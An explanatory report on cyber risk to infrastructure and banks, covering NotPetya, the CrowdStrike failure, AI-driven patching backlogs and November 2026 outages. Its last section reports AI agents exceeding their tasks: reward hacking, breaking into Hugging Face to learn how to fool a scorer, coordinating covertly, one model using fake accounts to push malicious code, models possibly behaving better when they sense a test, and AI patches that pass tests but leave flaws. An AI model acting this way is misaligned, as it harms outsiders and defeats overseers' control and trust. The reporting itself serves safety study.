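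In *Cyber Risk and the U.S. Financial System*, a staff study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee (2020) estimated how far such a problem would spread. They assumed that a cyberattack stopped one of the five banks from sending payments for a full day, while Fedwire kept crediting incoming payments to its account. Using the real payments for every day of 2018, they removed those sent by the attacked bank and recalculated how much each other bank would have had left in the evening. They counted a bank as impaired if this balance was unusually low for that bank, defined as more than two standard deviations below its average for the previous 30 days.

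On average, an attack on one of the five banks impaired 6% of institutions. But those institutions held 38% of all bank assets, not counting the attacked bank, because the largest banks make so many of their payments to one another. *Cyber risk and the U.S. financial system* (Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee, 2022), the later journal version, put the average at 31% of the network.

An impaired bank isn't necessarily insolvent, and it might borrow what it lacks. The main estimate assumes that other banks keep paying as usual, but they might hoard cash when money they expect doesn't arrive. In the simulation, hoarding impaired only slightly more banks, but the payments that banks did not make could total more than 2.5 times the country's daily economic output. Companies waiting for that money might be unable to pay suppliers or staff.

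A longer attack would do more damage. The average shortfall across the system grew from $122 billion on the first day to $1 trillion by the fifth. The Federal Reserve could lend banks the missing money, and regulators could relax their rules or close the banks temporarily. But if intruders had altered the attacked bank's data, a loan would not correct it. Staff would have to work out who owed what before they could safely send payments again, because Fedwire payments are final.

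Unlike storms or equipment faults, attackers can also choose when to strike. The effect was about 11% larger on days when payments are predictably heavy, and about 63% larger on the worst day for each bank. An attacker would need extensive inside information to predict that worst day, however.

The study estimates the consequences of a successful attack but not its likelihood. Large banks spend heavily on security, and keeping one from sending payments for five days would be much harder than stealing its customers' data. China's central bank also runs its country's main system for large payments. The same mechanism could operate there, but the size of the effect would depend on how concentrated the payments are and how much spare cash the banks hold.

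### Water, hospitals and dependence between sectors

The United States has roughly 50,000 community water systems, most of them small, rather than a national network like the power grid. An intruder who shuts one down affects a town or a city. Storage tanks give operators some time to respond, and staff can often work pumps and valves by hand. A national water emergency would therefore require many simultaneous attacks or a long blackout.

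Hospitals are also separate institutions, but they depend on almost all other infrastructure. Backup generators can keep a hospital lit only until they need more fuel. *What a doomsday cyberattack could look like* (Skinner, 2026) describes a 2018 study on catastrophic power outages from the National Infrastructure Advisory Council, which advises the US president. The council pointed out that a hospital might be first in line for electricity and still be unable to function because the water and sewage systems that serve it had no power.

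Such dependence can be mutual. Repair crews need telephones, fuel and roads to restore the grid, but phone networks and fuel pumps need electricity from the grid. Most of these services have some reserve, such as batteries at a phone mast or diesel in a tank. A blackout of a few hours therefore causes much less harm than one of several days, when many of the reserves run out at about the same time.

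Nobody knows exactly when a cyberattack would become a national emergency. The council found that officials did not understand the links between sectors well enough, or know how long many services could last without electricity. CSIS opens its analysis of a large AI-enabled attack with an imagined scene from 2030, in which people can't get cash, food or fuel, flights stop, and ventilators are about to fail. The scene is consistent with what engineers know about these links, but it comes with no estimate of how likely it is.

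It can also be hard to tell one spreading failure from several separate ones. Many Americans suspected a coordinated attack during a string of outages in November 2026, although officials found no evidence of one.

### Common software

An attacker can disrupt many organizations at once, without a cascade, if their systems share the same flaw. In June 2017, hackers hid malicious code in an update to accounting software that many companies in Ukraine used. The code, known as NotPetya, then spread between computers, partly through a Windows flaw for which many organizations had not installed Microsoft's patch. It made the infected computers unusable within hours.

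NotPetya spread to any company whose network was connected to an infected office in Ukraine. The Danish shipping company Maersk had to reinstall about 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers, and put its losses at up to $300 million. The drugmaker Merck and a European subsidiary of FedEx each lost hundreds of millions of dollars. The White House estimated the total damage at more than $10 billion. The United States and several allies blamed the Russian military. But the code also reached companies in Russia, including the oil producer Rosneft, so whoever released it either couldn't control its spread or didn't care.

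A trusted supplier can spread a failure quickly. In July 2024 the American security company CrowdStrike accidentally sent its customers a faulty update, which crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers by Microsoft's count. That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but they included many at airlines, banks, hospitals and emergency call centers. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but the affected computers could not start normally, and staff had to repair many of them one at a time. The insurance company Parametrix estimated that the largest American companies lost $5.4 billion. China was largely unaffected because few organizations there used CrowdStrike.

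In both cases, the victims were exposed because they had installed the same product or connected their network to someone who had. They did not need to be linked to one another by a power line or a debt. Eisenbach and colleagues found the same danger in banking. When they simulated the failure of a service provider with several large and medium-sized banks as clients, banks holding an average of 60% of assets became impaired, compared with 38% when one of the five largest banks failed.

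Neither NotPetya nor the CrowdStrike update caused a national blackout or, as far as is publicly known, destroyed industrial machinery. Many companies were working again within days. But the CrowdStrike failure was a mistake that the company began correcting almost at once, whereas an attacker with the same reach could have tried to make the damage permanent.

### Why a shared flaw is so dangerous

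A simple calculation shows how shared software changes the risk. If 100 utilities each have a 1% chance of failing in a given year, the expected number of failures is 100 × 0.01, or one a year. Suppose first that every utility runs different software with different weaknesses, so the failures are independent. The chance that exactly *k* utilities fail is then C(100, *k*) × 0.01^*k* × 0.99^(100 − *k*), where C(100, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* utilities out of 100. Summing this for *k* from 10 to 100 gives about 0.000000076, so ten or more utilities would fail in the same year about once in 13 million years.

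Now suppose all 100 utilities run the same product, which has one flaw, and there is a 1% chance each year that someone exploits it everywhere. The expected number of failures is still one a year. But ten or more utilities now fail together once in a hundred years on average, and when they do, all 100 fail.

| | Independent flaws | One shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Expected failures per year | 1 | 1 |
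| Chance that no utility fails | 37% | 99% |
| Chance that ten or more fail | About 1 in 13 million | 1 in 100 |

Even if the average number of failures is the same, failures do more harm when they happen together. When one utility fails, its neighbors can send repair crews, spare parts and perhaps some electricity, but when 100 fail at once, the neighbors have none of these to spare.

Real utilities fall somewhere between these two cases, because they share some products and differ in others. Breaking into a utility's network also doesn't necessarily stop its service, as the Polish farms showed. But even if only ten of the 100 utilities shared the flaw, there would still be a 1% chance each year of all ten failing together.

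AI could make the shared case worse by letting more people search widely used products for unknown flaws, which probably raises the chance that someone exploits one. AI agents could also work on all 100 companies at once, whereas the attackers in Ukraine in 2015 attacked three.

A quiet record is also weak evidence of safety. In the shared case, there are no failures in 99 years out of 100, so the chance of ten quiet years in a row is 0.99 to the tenth power, or about 90%. An official looking back on such a decade would see fewer failures than in the independent case and might conclude that the utilities were safer.

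### How well does the sceptics' case hold up?

Sceptics can still point out that people have warned of a catastrophic cyberattack on infrastructure since the 1990s, yet the attacks that have cut off electricity did so for only a few hours. Stuxnet, the best-known case of physical destruction, wrecked about 1,000 uranium centrifuges in Iran around 2010, but it took a very well-resourced team years to prepare. In 2017 attackers broke into the safety system of an industrial plant. Lee and Conway believe they intended to kill people, but the plant shut down safely. Storms do much more damage to power grids every year than hackers do.

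The political scientist Lennart Maschmeyer argues that a hacking operation can rarely be fast, powerful and well controlled at once, because improving one of these usually makes another worse. The attackers of 2015 controlled their operation well but needed months of preparation to cause a blackout of a few hours. NotPetya did enormous damage but spread out of control.

Political and financial motives also explain some of the restraint. Governments that could cause a blackout may fear retaliation, and most criminals would rather have a ransom. On the technical side, attacks on industrial equipment have needed scarce specialists, each site has been different, and staff have been able to fall back on manual operation.

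AI weakens the first of these most. A skilled team spent more than six months on the Ukrainian attack, much of it learning how the companies' systems worked. AI agents already do much of the equivalent work in office networks and have completed short attacks on simulated industrial systems. Specialists were becoming less scarce even before then. Dragos told Congress in 2018 that it was tracking five groups targeting industrial control systems, and Lee and Conway say it now tracks more than twenty. They attribute the increase to more attackers as well as better detection, though their company sells products to defend against such groups.

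AI helps less with the shortage of people who understand the physical process, because an agent usually has no copy of the plant to practice on. Breaking in is probably already much easier than causing the intended effect.

Differences between sites protect infrastructure less than they used to, and AI is only part of the reason. Lee and Conway say these differences made infrastructure defensible for decades because attackers had to adapt their work to each site. Operators have since moved toward standard equipment, for good practical reasons. Investigators later found PIPEDREAM, a set of hacking tools that could work against many kinds of industrial site and had not yet been used. AI could weaken the remaining protection by reading the manuals for unfamiliar equipment and rewriting an attack for each site, which is tedious work for people.

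Variety in equipment protects less against an attacker who wants to break controllers than against one who wants to manipulate them, because breaking them takes less knowledge. The intruders in Poland disabled controllers from different manufacturers in one day, apparently with partial automation, though the farms kept generating power without them. An AI system that could adapt destructive code to 1,000 sites might therefore do a lot of expensive damage long before it could cause cascading failures across a grid.

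The sceptics' strongest argument is that crews can operate equipment manually. A hacker can take over the computer that opens a breaker, but cannot stop an engineer from driving to the substation and closing it by hand. Better AI hacking would not directly change that. Ukraine recovered quickly in 2015 because its crews still knew how to run the network without automation, and quick-thinking operators also limited the harm at the smaller Polish plant.

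But manual work requires enough skilled people at each site. Three companies could send crews to their own substations, while an attack on 100 companies would leave many sites waiting for someone who knew what to do. A company that has automated heavily may have few such people left. Manual work also can't stop a cascade that lasts 24 seconds, and it helps afterward only if the equipment still works. The 2016 attempt on Kyiv's protective relays is therefore a better warning of what a long emergency would involve than the blackout itself.

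## Can defenders repair flaws faster than attackers can use them?

Defenders can now find flaws much faster than they can repair them. AI models found tens of thousands of possible vulnerabilities in 2026, but people still have to check each one, test a patch, and install it on every affected machine. Companies whose products update themselves may stay ahead of attackers, but many operators of critical infrastructure probably won't. A series of American outages in November 2026 also raised the worry that hurried repairs can interrupt service.

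### Arguments for defense and for attack

Defenders' main advantage is that they can search for flaws before attackers do. A software company can use AI to search its product's source code, the text that programmers write, before releasing the product. Attackers often have only the finished program, which is harder to read. One patch then protects every customer who installs it. If the software is open-source, meaning anyone can read and reuse its code, the same patch can protect hospitals in both Wuhan and Ohio.

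Each repair also removes a flaw that attackers might have found later, so the number of remaining flaws should fall if defenders find them faster than programmers create them. *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance, who expects discovery and patching to follow a "bell curve" that peaks and then declines. Steinhauer calls this a hope, and whether it happens depends partly on how many flaws new software contains.

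Attackers need only one unpatched machine. A published patch also shows them where the flaw was, because they can compare the old and new versions of the program and work out what was fixed. Customers who delay installing the patch may therefore be in more danger than before it came out. Comparing versions this way used to require scarce specialists. The best AI models can already find and exploit flaws without being told where they are, and a patch makes that easier.

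Mistakes also harm defenders more than attackers. An attacker whose exploit fails can try again a minute later, but a bank that installs a faulty patch may cut off its own customers. AI speeds up trial and error more than careful testing on machines that must keep running. It therefore probably helps defenders most before a product is released, and attackers most in the days after a patch comes out.

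### Twice as many known flaws

Researchers and companies recorded more than 100,000 new vulnerabilities between January and mid-November 2026, over twice the total for all of 2025 (Loupia, 2026, *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu'en 2025*). The figures come from the security company VulnCheck, which says researchers found most of the flaws with AI's help. Attackers have exploited about 1.4% of them, a share that has stayed roughly steady.

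The share has held steady at 1.4%, but attackers are using about twice as many flaws as before. That share amounts to 1,400 flaws out of 100,000, up from fewer than 700 in 2025, when the total was below 50,000. Defenders don't know in advance which flaws attackers will use.

The danger hasn't necessarily doubled, because most newly recorded flaws were probably in the software already, and finding them is the first step toward repairing them. A criminal group with a fixed staff might also carry out no more break-ins than before, even with more flaws to choose from. But AI agents let groups do more with the same staff, and attackers have had little time to exploit flaws that researchers recorded in October or November.

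Flaws found by AI do not seem unusually easy to exploit. Attackers had used 1.3% of them, about the same share as for other flaws, according to a VulnCheck study described in *Les failles de sécurité détectées par l'IA ne s'avèrent pas plus faciles*. The problem is mostly their number. Microsoft's monthly update fixed about 1,400 flaws in October 2026, up from about 170 a year earlier, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes*.

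Large organizations can't install every patch at once, so they have to choose which to install first. Many use severity scores, which rate how much harm a flaw could do. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) argues that they should also consider whether attackers are already using the flaw, whether attackers can reach the affected machine, and how serious its failure would be.

### Project Glasswing's backlog

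Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on April 7, 2026, and chose partners, including Microsoft and Cisco, to receive its Mythos model. Anthropic also searches open-source projects for flaws itself and reports them to the people who maintain the code, many of whom are volunteers. It records these findings in a public ledger.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) compares the ledger at two dates.

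| | September 8 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Total findings | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Made public | 2,736 | 7,349 |
| Marked as fixed | 202 | 217 |
| Withdrawn | 245 | 419 |
| Duplicates | 2 | 1,670 |

In two months, Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings and marked only 15 more as fixed. The trade press covered this gap, for example in Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026).

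Maintainers have patched more flaws than the 217 in the ledger. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, checked VulnCheck's analysis against Anthropic's own dashboard, which counts 629 patched flaws, including those whose maintainers never replied to the report. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 projects by then, so maintainers had patched about one in eight, compared with one in 23 by the ledger's count. Many of the reports were recent, since the total in early September was 2,096, according to Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. Neither count includes the flaws that partners repaired in their own products, and outsiders can't tell how many there were. VulnCheck also sells vulnerability data, which may explain some of its harsh tone.

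Even by the more favorable count, seven out of eight reported flaws were still unpatched. Most findings had not reached a maintainer at all, mainly because people have to check them first. According to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), the company had found more than 29,000 possible flaws but had been able to review only about 6,000 by hand. The new service lets projects ask for reports that nobody at Anthropic has reviewed, so maintainers get them sooner but have to do the checking themselves.

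Checking reported flaws can take a lot of work for little result. The maintainers of curl, a free data-transfer program, had assessed 25 of 34 published reports from Anthropic by early November, according to VulnCheck. They rejected 19 and rated the other six as low severity. Cornelißen cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of its findings as high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. After repeated false alarms, volunteer maintainers may be slower to open the next report, even if it describes a real flaw.

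AI could also help by writing the patches. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 write patches for six serious and complicated flaws. They counted a patch as successful only if it blocked every known way of exploiting the flaw and did not wrongly change how the program behaved. Both models had a low success rate. They often blocked only some of the ways of exploiting a flaw, or added a check that passed the tests but left the underlying cause in place. The researchers chose hard cases, and their results may already be out of date because developers have since released stronger models. But a patch that only appears to work is dangerous, because the operator stops worrying about the flaw.

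In October, Anthropic gave more defenders access to its models for finding flaws. Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that experts still consider repair the bottleneck.

### How an early exploit changes the odds

Patches protect only the machines that have them, so how soon an exploit appears matters a great deal. Suppose a company publishes a patch, and every 30 days its customers install it on half of the remaining unpatched machines. After *t* days, the share still unpatched is (1/2)^(*t*/30).

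| When the exploit appears | Machines still exposed |
|---|---|
| 60 days after the patch | 25% |
| 30 days after | 50% |
| 7 days after | 85% |
| 2 days after | 95% |
| Before the patch | 100% |

With customers patching at the same speed, three-quarters of the machines are already safe if an exploit takes 60 days to appear, but almost none are if it takes two days.

Patching somewhat faster doesn't solve this. If customers halved the unpatched share every 15 days instead of every 30, the share left after 60 days would fall from 25% to about 6%, but the share left after two days would fall only from 95% to 91%. To reach 25% within two days, they would have to halve the unpatched share every day. Only automatic updates are likely to achieve that across many organizations.

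Even after 300 days, about ten of 10,000 machines would still lack the patch, and an attacker may need only one of them. Patching is also less uniform in practice than the formula assumes. A phone may update itself overnight, while the controller at a pumping station waits for a planned shutdown. The machines that stay exposed longest therefore include many that control physical equipment.

### The outages of November 2026

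In the United States, a run of failures in mid-November clearly showed the risks of changing complicated systems. Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service for organizations, failed first, on November 12. Kuo (2026) notes in *Patch Me If You Can* that users in more than 70 countries reported problems with Outlook, Microsoft's email program.

Most Exchange Online users could not open their mailboxes for nearly 24 hours, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft Traces Outlook Outage to Gateway Fix and Teams Routing Shift* (2026). In July, Microsoft had begun installing a software fix on its gateway servers, which carry traffic between users and the service. The fix caused no visible trouble for more than three months. Then Microsoft moved traffic from Teams, its chat and meeting service, onto the same gateway while nearly 14% of the gateway's capacity was out of use. About 15 hours later, servers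 began to freeze under the load, and automatic controls sent their work to the remaining servers. At the worst point, more than 80% of the servers had stopped responding.

Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026), dated November 20, attributes an outage to a hidden Windows defect in a configuration that Exchange Online used. It says planned maintenance, extra Teams traffic and the daily peak in North America would not have caused one without that defect. Microsoft's tests had not reproduced the mix of traffic and hardware that exposed the defect.

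On Friday, November 13, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) halted departures nationwide for more than four hours after a flood of data destabilized aircraft communications and radar feeds. Officials traced the flood to the replacement of old copper wire with fiber-optic cable in Arkansas, according to ABC News' *What to know about recent tech outages spurring cyberattack fears* (2026). IANS's *US Senator says recent outages show no sign of cyberattack so far* (2026) reports that a contractor had also been installing a new router there. The network recovered after the FAA disconnected that site and another in Texas.

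On Monday, November 16, JPMorgan Chase had technical problems that delayed online transactions at several large banks. Customers of Bank of America, Wells Fargo, U.S. Bank and Truist also reported trouble reaching their accounts. JPMorgan blamed a "software bug". United Airlines delayed some flights the same day because of a separate technology problem.

On Tuesday, November 17, some Apple users could not use Apple Pay, the App Store or iCloud, and the company blamed an internal update. The National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence and protects government networks, confirmed a slowdown on a classified internal network. It said the slowdown happened during "scheduled routine maintenance" and did not affect its most important work.

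### Cyberattack, hurried patching or coincidence?

Senior officials denied that the outages were cyberattacks. Markwayne Mullin, the homeland security secretary, claimed "98 percent certainty" (Tangermann, *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI*, 2026) and called the cases "individually unrelated" (International Business Times, *Cyber Experts Mostly Blame Interconnected Systems and AI 'Patching' For Outages*, 2026). Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, had less reason than the administration might have had to play down an attack. He saw no sign of one either, though he described his view as preliminary. None of the companies or agencies reported an attack.

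The evidence of harm from rushed patching is mixed. The Washington Sun, relying on three anonymous sources, reported that bank executives and the NSA had told Congress that rushed patches for AI-found flaws overwhelmed their systems. Crosscheck's *Did Bank CEOs and the NSA Tell Congress* (2026), a fact-check from November 18, found that official explanations from the FAA, JPMorgan and the NSA contradicted the report. The FAA's explanation clearly does, but the statements from JPMorgan and the NSA neither confirm the report nor rule it out, because a faulty patch can cause a "software bug" and maintenance can include installing patches.

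Other people, identified by name or position, have since supported it. A spokesperson for Warner's team told Forlini that botched patches were linked to both the bank outages and the NSA's. Brian Moynihan, the chief executive of Bank of America, said publicly on November 24 that real-time AI security patching was behind recent banking glitches (Betz, 2026, *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages*). Moynihan is well placed to know what happened at his own bank, but he also has a reason to prefer this explanation, because customers may forgive a bank for being too eager to protect them.

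| Outage | Public evidence of hurried patching for AI-found flaws | Still unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | None clear; an earlier software fix contributed | Whether that fix repaired a security flaw |
| Flights | None; workers were upgrading old equipment | The root cause of the data flood |
| Banks | Moynihan, Warner's spokesperson and anonymous sources | Which patches failed, and at which banks |
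| Apple | None; the company blamed an internal update | What the update was for |
| NSA | Warner's spokesperson and anonymous sources | Whether the maintenance included such patches |

The security specialist Bruce Schneier thinks the outages were a coincidence and had almost nothing to do with AI. In *We Get the Infrastructure We Pay For*, Schneier (2026) blames old, centralized systems and companies that treat spare capacity as waste. His explanation fits the aviation failure better than the patching explanation does. For the banks, both could be true, since an old system with little spare capacity is more likely to fail when staff change it in a hurry.

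### Operators that cannot keep up

Any patch changes a working system and can break something. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Recent tech outages raise concerns over how agencies, businesses maintain critical systems*, reports that former security officials see this danger in pressure to fix flaws quickly. Suppose each patch has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a serious outage. An organization that installs 170 patches in a month has a 1.7% chance of at least one outage, and one that installs 1,400 has a 13% chance. These odds are invented, and suppliers usually bundle many patches into one update. But an organization that installs eight times as many patches must make each one much safer to stay as reliable.

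Careful testing would help, but attackers may build an exploit while it is under way. A large organization can install a patch on a few machines first, watch for trouble, and keep the old version ready, but this takes money and staff. Bank of America put 3,000 employees and 1,000 contractors to work on flaws found by Mythos and other frontier models, but still had outages, according to PYMNTS's *Bank of America Deploys 4,000 Workers to Patch Vulnerabilities* (2026).

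Few operators have anything like those resources. A small water utility may have no security specialist, and a rural hospital may depend on an outside contractor with many other clients. In *‘What the hell is going on?’*, Geller (2026) expects businesses with aging computers to struggle because nobody designed those systems for today's threats. Even well-funded operators can do little about control equipment that they can rarely restart or whose supplier no longer issues patches.

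These operators have to rely more on keeping intruders away from the flaw. They can disconnect a controller from the internet, restrict the link between the office network and the plant, and keep staff who can work the equipment by hand. These measures don't require a patch, but they can be hard for a small utility, which may have connected its pumps because it had too few people to visit them.

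## Could AI agents attack infrastructure without being ordered to?

AI agents have already broken into real organizations that nobody told them to attack. In the largest known case, in July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. The best-documented cases happened during cybersecurity tests and harmed no infrastructure. But an agent with a different task could have a reason to break into a bank or power company, and the victim's government might wrongly blame a rival state.

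### How an ordinary task can lead to a break-in

Developers train agents partly by trial and error. The agent attempts a task, an automated scorer grades the result, and training makes the behavior that earned a good grade more likely. If the scorer checks only the result, the agent can earn a good grade in a way nobody intended, which researchers call reward hacking.

OpenAI gives an example in its technical report on the Hugging Face incident. An agent in training had to publish a post showing a particular time, but the website had no way to set the time. The agent gave itself full control of the machine, changed the time, and received a reward. Gaining control was only a step toward finishing this task, but it helps with many tasks. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common during one of the training runs behind the model that led the July attack.

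An agent also needs a target it can reach. In May 2026 OpenAI unintentionally gave another of its agents an impossible task, which was to fill in a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive without internet access. The agent kept trying, and attacked one of the few systems it could reach, an internal service that supplies agents with software. That attempt failed, but within three weeks other agents had reached the internet through the same service. They had also begun leaving notes for one another there, at first to ask for a missing file.

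OpenAI's staff had chances to stop this. On June 27, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity in the research network. Staff traced it to a hacking test and let the test continue. On July 5, after heavy traffic from agents knocked out the software service, staff discovered that agents had taken administrator control of it. They replaced the service, blocked the flaw, and let the tests resume on July 7. The people in charge of incident response did not yet realize how much the agents were communicating.

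### The break-in at Hugging Face

The tests used ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit a given flaw in a program and retrieve a hidden piece of data as proof. The set includes 198 tasks that no model had solved in OpenAI's tests, some of which are probably impossible. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work alone. Some agents with unsolved tasks found one another through the software service and set up a message board. Of the tasks agents discussed there, 93% were among the unsolved 198.

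METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. Some agents coordinated the others and gave them assignments. On July 10, one agent found working Hugging Face login credentials exposed on the internet. The next day, agents found flaws that let them read private files and then run their own commands on Hugging Face's servers. Hundreds of others stopped what they were doing and joined in. According to OpenAI, the agents went from controlling one small part of the platform to having administrator access across several groups of servers in under 13 hours.

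The agents had already worked out how to generate the hidden data for any task. But after reading the paper that describes ExploitGym, they expected the scorer to also check how they had obtained it. METR infers that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. METR had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The model classified 97 as seeking information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 as seeking solutions or records of other attempts. OpenAI puts more emphasis on the search for solutions. Either way, the attack was unnecessary, because OpenAI had not set up the check the agents expected, and they could have received full marks by submitting the data they already had.

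Many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack went beyond their task. One concluded, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR describes one agent that refused to take part. Others ruled out only specific actions. One vetoed a plan to email a real researcher for access, and another held back from restarting or deleting Hugging Face's running machines. A few agents considered telling a human what was happening, but METR found none that tried.

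METR had unusually good access, but its inquiry was short. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, more than they could read, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which METR says are often unreliable. OpenAI also set the scope of the inquiry and could remove confidential details, though METR says these removals did not affect its conclusions. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release, and roughly 5% came from GPT-5.6 Sol.

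Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI did not know its agents were attacking Hugging Face. Hugging Face shut the intruders out on July 13 and disclosed the attack on July 16. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On July 19 an alert led OpenAI's staff to agents attacking OpenAI's own systems. The next day the staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. Hugging Face recognized two of them as credentials it had already replaced because of the attack, and the companies realized that they were probably investigating the same incident.

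OpenAI publicly disclosed the attack on July 21. It blocked ExploitGym, shut down the research model and related models, and began rebuilding the systems that the agents had compromised. Hugging Face reported the attack to law enforcement, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

### The British test of Claude Mythos 5

Later that month, AISI found that agents in one of its own tests had acted against real people. UK AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs, in which seven models tried to solve challenges on simulated networks. In ten of these runs, agents took 19 actions against people or organizations outside the test. GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in one run. Mythos 5 took the other 17, in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

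In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project. It created several fake identities and used their accounts to press the maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but said that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on someone's vigilance.

AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, which meant Mythos 5 could reach outsiders without having to escape from anything. AISI had also switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking. It had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because this had not seemed necessary with earlier models. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the challenge look impossible to solve within the rules. But Mythos 5 also targeted outsiders in some runs where it had everything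 it needed, so apparently impossible tasks cannot fully explain its behavior. The activity began on July 25. AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving the network on July 28 and ended all the runs within an hour.

Mythos 5 may have thought the maintainer was part of the simulation, so AISI replayed the scenario with simulated people to investigate. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (UK AISI, 2026) reports that telling the model its target was a real person with no connection to the test did not lower the attack rate. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model often attacked even in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The model also often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated.

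That conclusion was true in the replays, so they are weaker evidence of what the model would do to real people. But Mythos 5 had reasoned the same way in July, when the people were real. A notice on a utility's login page saying that real customers depend on the system would probably be poor protection against such an agent.

Järviniemi and colleagues found similar behavior in models from other developers. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also said more often that they were being tested. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the improvement comes from better training or from awareness of the test. If it comes mostly from awareness, the newer models may behave worse in real work than in tests. By contrast, UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned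 supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made such attacks more often than the older GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5, again with its hacking filters off.

### How far these cases reach

The agents at OpenAI and AISI already had orders to hack something, so attacking the wrong target was a smaller step for them than for an agent doing office work. But agents have also taken unauthorized actions during tasks that didn't involve hacking. The OpenAI agent that attacked the software service in May was filling in a spreadsheet. Another agent that month used a stranger's exposed Hugging Face credentials to look for a file of protein data it needed. Neither did much damage.

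Safeguards would probably have helped a lot. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI gave models the instructions and software that its paying customers get, and found that attacks on systems outside the task could fall more than a hundredfold. With the same reduction in July, about seven agents would have joined the attack instead of 700. They would probably also have achieved less, since METR thinks the group did things that no agent could have done alone. But AI companies often do research without these safeguards, and anyone who runs an open-weight model can leave them out.

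Serious cases also seem to be rare. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of roughly 481 million records of its models' activity, which found four incidents in which Claude had entered real outside systems, all during hacking tests. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had connected it to the internet. Four in 481 million is a poor guide to the risk in ordinary use, because many of those agents probably had no way to reach an outside system. METR has documented dozens more incidents of agents misbehaving at the major AI companies, according to The Decoder.

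### What an attack on a grid or bank would need

Hugging Face runs an internet service that accepts files from strangers. Several further conditions would have to be met before an AI agent could cut off a city's electricity or stop a bank's payments without being ordered to, and more capable models would meet only some of them.

| Condition | In the Hugging Face attack | Would more capable models supply it? |
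|---|---|---|
| A reason to enter the target | Agents hoped to find clues about the scorer | No, this depends on the task and on training |
| A route into its network | Exposed credentials and flaws in online servers | Often, unless the operator has disconnected the equipment |
| Enough time inside | About two days | Partly, by working faster |
| The ability to stop a vital service | Agents did not try | Probably soon for office computers, later for physical equipment |
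| Damage that staff cannot quickly undo | None reported | Partly, but backups and manual operation would still help |

An agent might enter an infrastructure network to complete its task. For example, an agent that has to forecast electricity prices might want a power company's private data, and one that has to recover a missing payment might look for it inside a bank. An agent would have less reason to shut the service down, since that would rarely help with the task.

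But agents can disrupt a service without meaning to. The volume of the agents' activity caused the outage of OpenAI's software service in early July. Operational technology would handle such traffic worse than office computers do. Cleaning up after an intrusion can also interrupt a service. OpenAI had to rebuild many of its systems after finding intruders with administrator access, and a bank might have to stop sending payments during a similar rebuild. The first serious harm from an unordered attack is therefore more likely to be a side effect than deliberate sabotage.

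A bank is probably more exposed than a grid, because an agent could stop payments without understanding any machinery. A large blackout would probably also require disabling several parts of a grid at once, and an agent would need a reason to do that. An agent could more easily cause widespread harm through shared software. Mythos 5 was trying to solve one challenge, but if the maintainer had approved its code, other users of the project could have received it.

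People may also create some of the missing conditions. A utility that uses an agent to manage its network gives the agent access to that network and permission to change it. This becomes more tempting as models get better at the work. It is unclear whether better models also stay within their instructions more reliably, because the results for Claude and GPT-6 Astra conflict.

### How it would look to a rival government

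OpenAI says its agents behaved much as human attackers do in a coordinated operation. They also worked partly through accounts and computers belonging to other organizations' customers, so the trail led through uninvolved people. OpenAI took nine days from the first intrusion on July 11 to suspect its own agents, even though it was a customer of Hugging Face and the two companies could share information directly.

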